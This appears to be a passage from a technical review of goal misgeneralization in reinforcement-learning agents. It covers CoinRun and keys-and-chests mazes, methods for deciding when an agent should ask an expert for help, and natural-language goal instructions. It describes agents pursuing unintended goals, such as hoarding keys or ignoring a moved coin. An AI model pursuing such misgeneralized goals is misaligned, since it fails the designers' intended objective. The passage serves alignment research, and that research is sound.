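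The researchers trained a weak agent with the coin at the end of the level and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played the random levels, and at any step it could ask the expert to choose its move. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels. They compared methods at the same rate of requests rather than penalizing each request.

Five of the methods used the weak agent's own uncertainty. In one, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely move is below a threshold taken from its behavior in training. All five did better than giving the agent no help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the middle.

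Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what ordinary observations have in common and flags those that lie far from them. It barely beat the uncertainty methods when applied to the raw picture, and did better when applied to the weak agent's internal features. Asking at random clearly beat the uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detector. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has made its mistake.

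Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, to find out how much better a method could be. Both did far better than everything else. The program that received the raw picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the weak agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. They conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin, so no method that relies on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

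In keys and chests, the agent needs to ask at a less obvious moment. Suppose it holds one key, one closed chest is left, and a loose key lies nearby. It has seen all three objects in nearly every training level. The only new feature is that there are no other chests, and an agent that never had to count chests may not notice this.

The uncertainty methods would probably fail here for the same reason as in CoinRun. The agent has practiced going to nearby keys more than anything else, so it will probably be confident when it needs help. It may become uncertain once the loose keys run out, but by then it will already have made the detours. Help at that stage could still keep the agent from spending the rest of the episode at the inventory icons.

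An anomaly detector that works from the image is more likely to help, since ten keys and three chests look different from three keys and ten chests. A surplus of keys might stand out more than a single misplaced coin. But the detector might then flag the level from the first frame, when the agent still needs three keys and is right to fetch one. The agent would then ask for help with moves it could make on its own, because the detector would be responding to an unusual maze rather than to a useless key.

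Asking for help also has to save the agent more reward than it loses. A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), gives the agent a penalty for each step on which the expert is in control, equal to a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If an expert opens three chests in 60 steps, its average is 0.05, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.01 per step of help. The short detour in the corridor loses the agent only 0.008, so asking isn't worthwhile. When the hoarder goes after seven surplus keys and runs out of time before reaching the chest, it loses a reward of almost 1. Five steps of help would take it to the chest for a total penalty of 0.25, even with $\alpha = 1$.

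The number of steps the expert helps with also matters. An agent that goes to the nearest object needs only one step of help in the corridor, because after that step the chest is nearer than the key. An agent that prefers any key to any chest would turn back as soon as the expert stopped helping.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random did surprisingly well again. In 10 of the 19, performance rose substantially when they replaced the method's candidate policies with ones trained on the test conditions. They take this as evidence that simple thresholds on uncertainty or novelty can't express good rules for when to ask.

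One of their environments is Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted. The agent there moves from easy levels to hard ones, but keys don't go from scarce to plentiful, so the result measures how well help works on harder levels rather than how well it corrects a wrong goal. In another environment, DoorKey, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It trains on a 5 × 5 grid and is tested on an 8 × 8 one. A simple uncertainty threshold came close to the best attainable result there, but the key is always useful, so the agent needs help only with finding its way.

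Their way of choosing a method without access to the test levels would also work poorly for hoarding. They have a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent play the training levels, with the fully trained agent as its expert. This favors methods that detect a lack of skill, because that is what causes the undertrained copy's mistakes. Neither agent ever has to leave a key behind in these levels.

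### Stating the goal in words

A reward of 1 for opening a chest doesn't specify what the agent did right. An instruction such as "open the chests" could give the agent more information. Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), takes this approach, using task descriptions in ordinary language to bias an agent towards the intended goal. The code builds on BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions, and one demonstration shows an agent following the instruction "go to the key".

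An agent that learns language from scratch learns what words mean only from its training. If every level contains 3 keys and 10 chests and comes with the instruction "open the chests", the agent can learn to associate those words with collecting keys. Adding the instruction "collect the keys", with a reward for keys, would force it to distinguish the two to some extent, because it could ignore the chests only when told to collect keys. But it could still collect every key under both instructions without losing any reward.

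An agent that already understands language might do better, since it could use what it already knows about keys and chests. However, keys with no function influenced the route of the language-model agent discussed earlier, even though its prompt stated the goal. Dorn and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found something similar in a simple environment where they could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the choice among them was often inexplicable.

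Language does offer one way to practice leaving keys behind when the designer can't produce surplus keys. Suppose the instruction gives a number $m$, as in "open one chest", and the agent gets no reward for any chest beyond that number. The most it can earn in a level with $K$ keys and $C$ chests is then

$$\min(K, C, m).$$

With 3 keys, 10 chests and $m=1$, two of the keys are worthless, even though chests are plentiful. An agent that fetched all three keys before opening a chest would lose a little return, and it would lose more if the designer also penalized collecting keys. Varying $m$ between episodes would make the agent compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests that still give reward.

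It is unclear whether this would carry over to mazes with few chests. The agent would learn to compare its keys with a number in the instruction, but in the test it has to compare them with the chests it can see. If told to open ten chests in a maze that contains three, it might collect ten keys.
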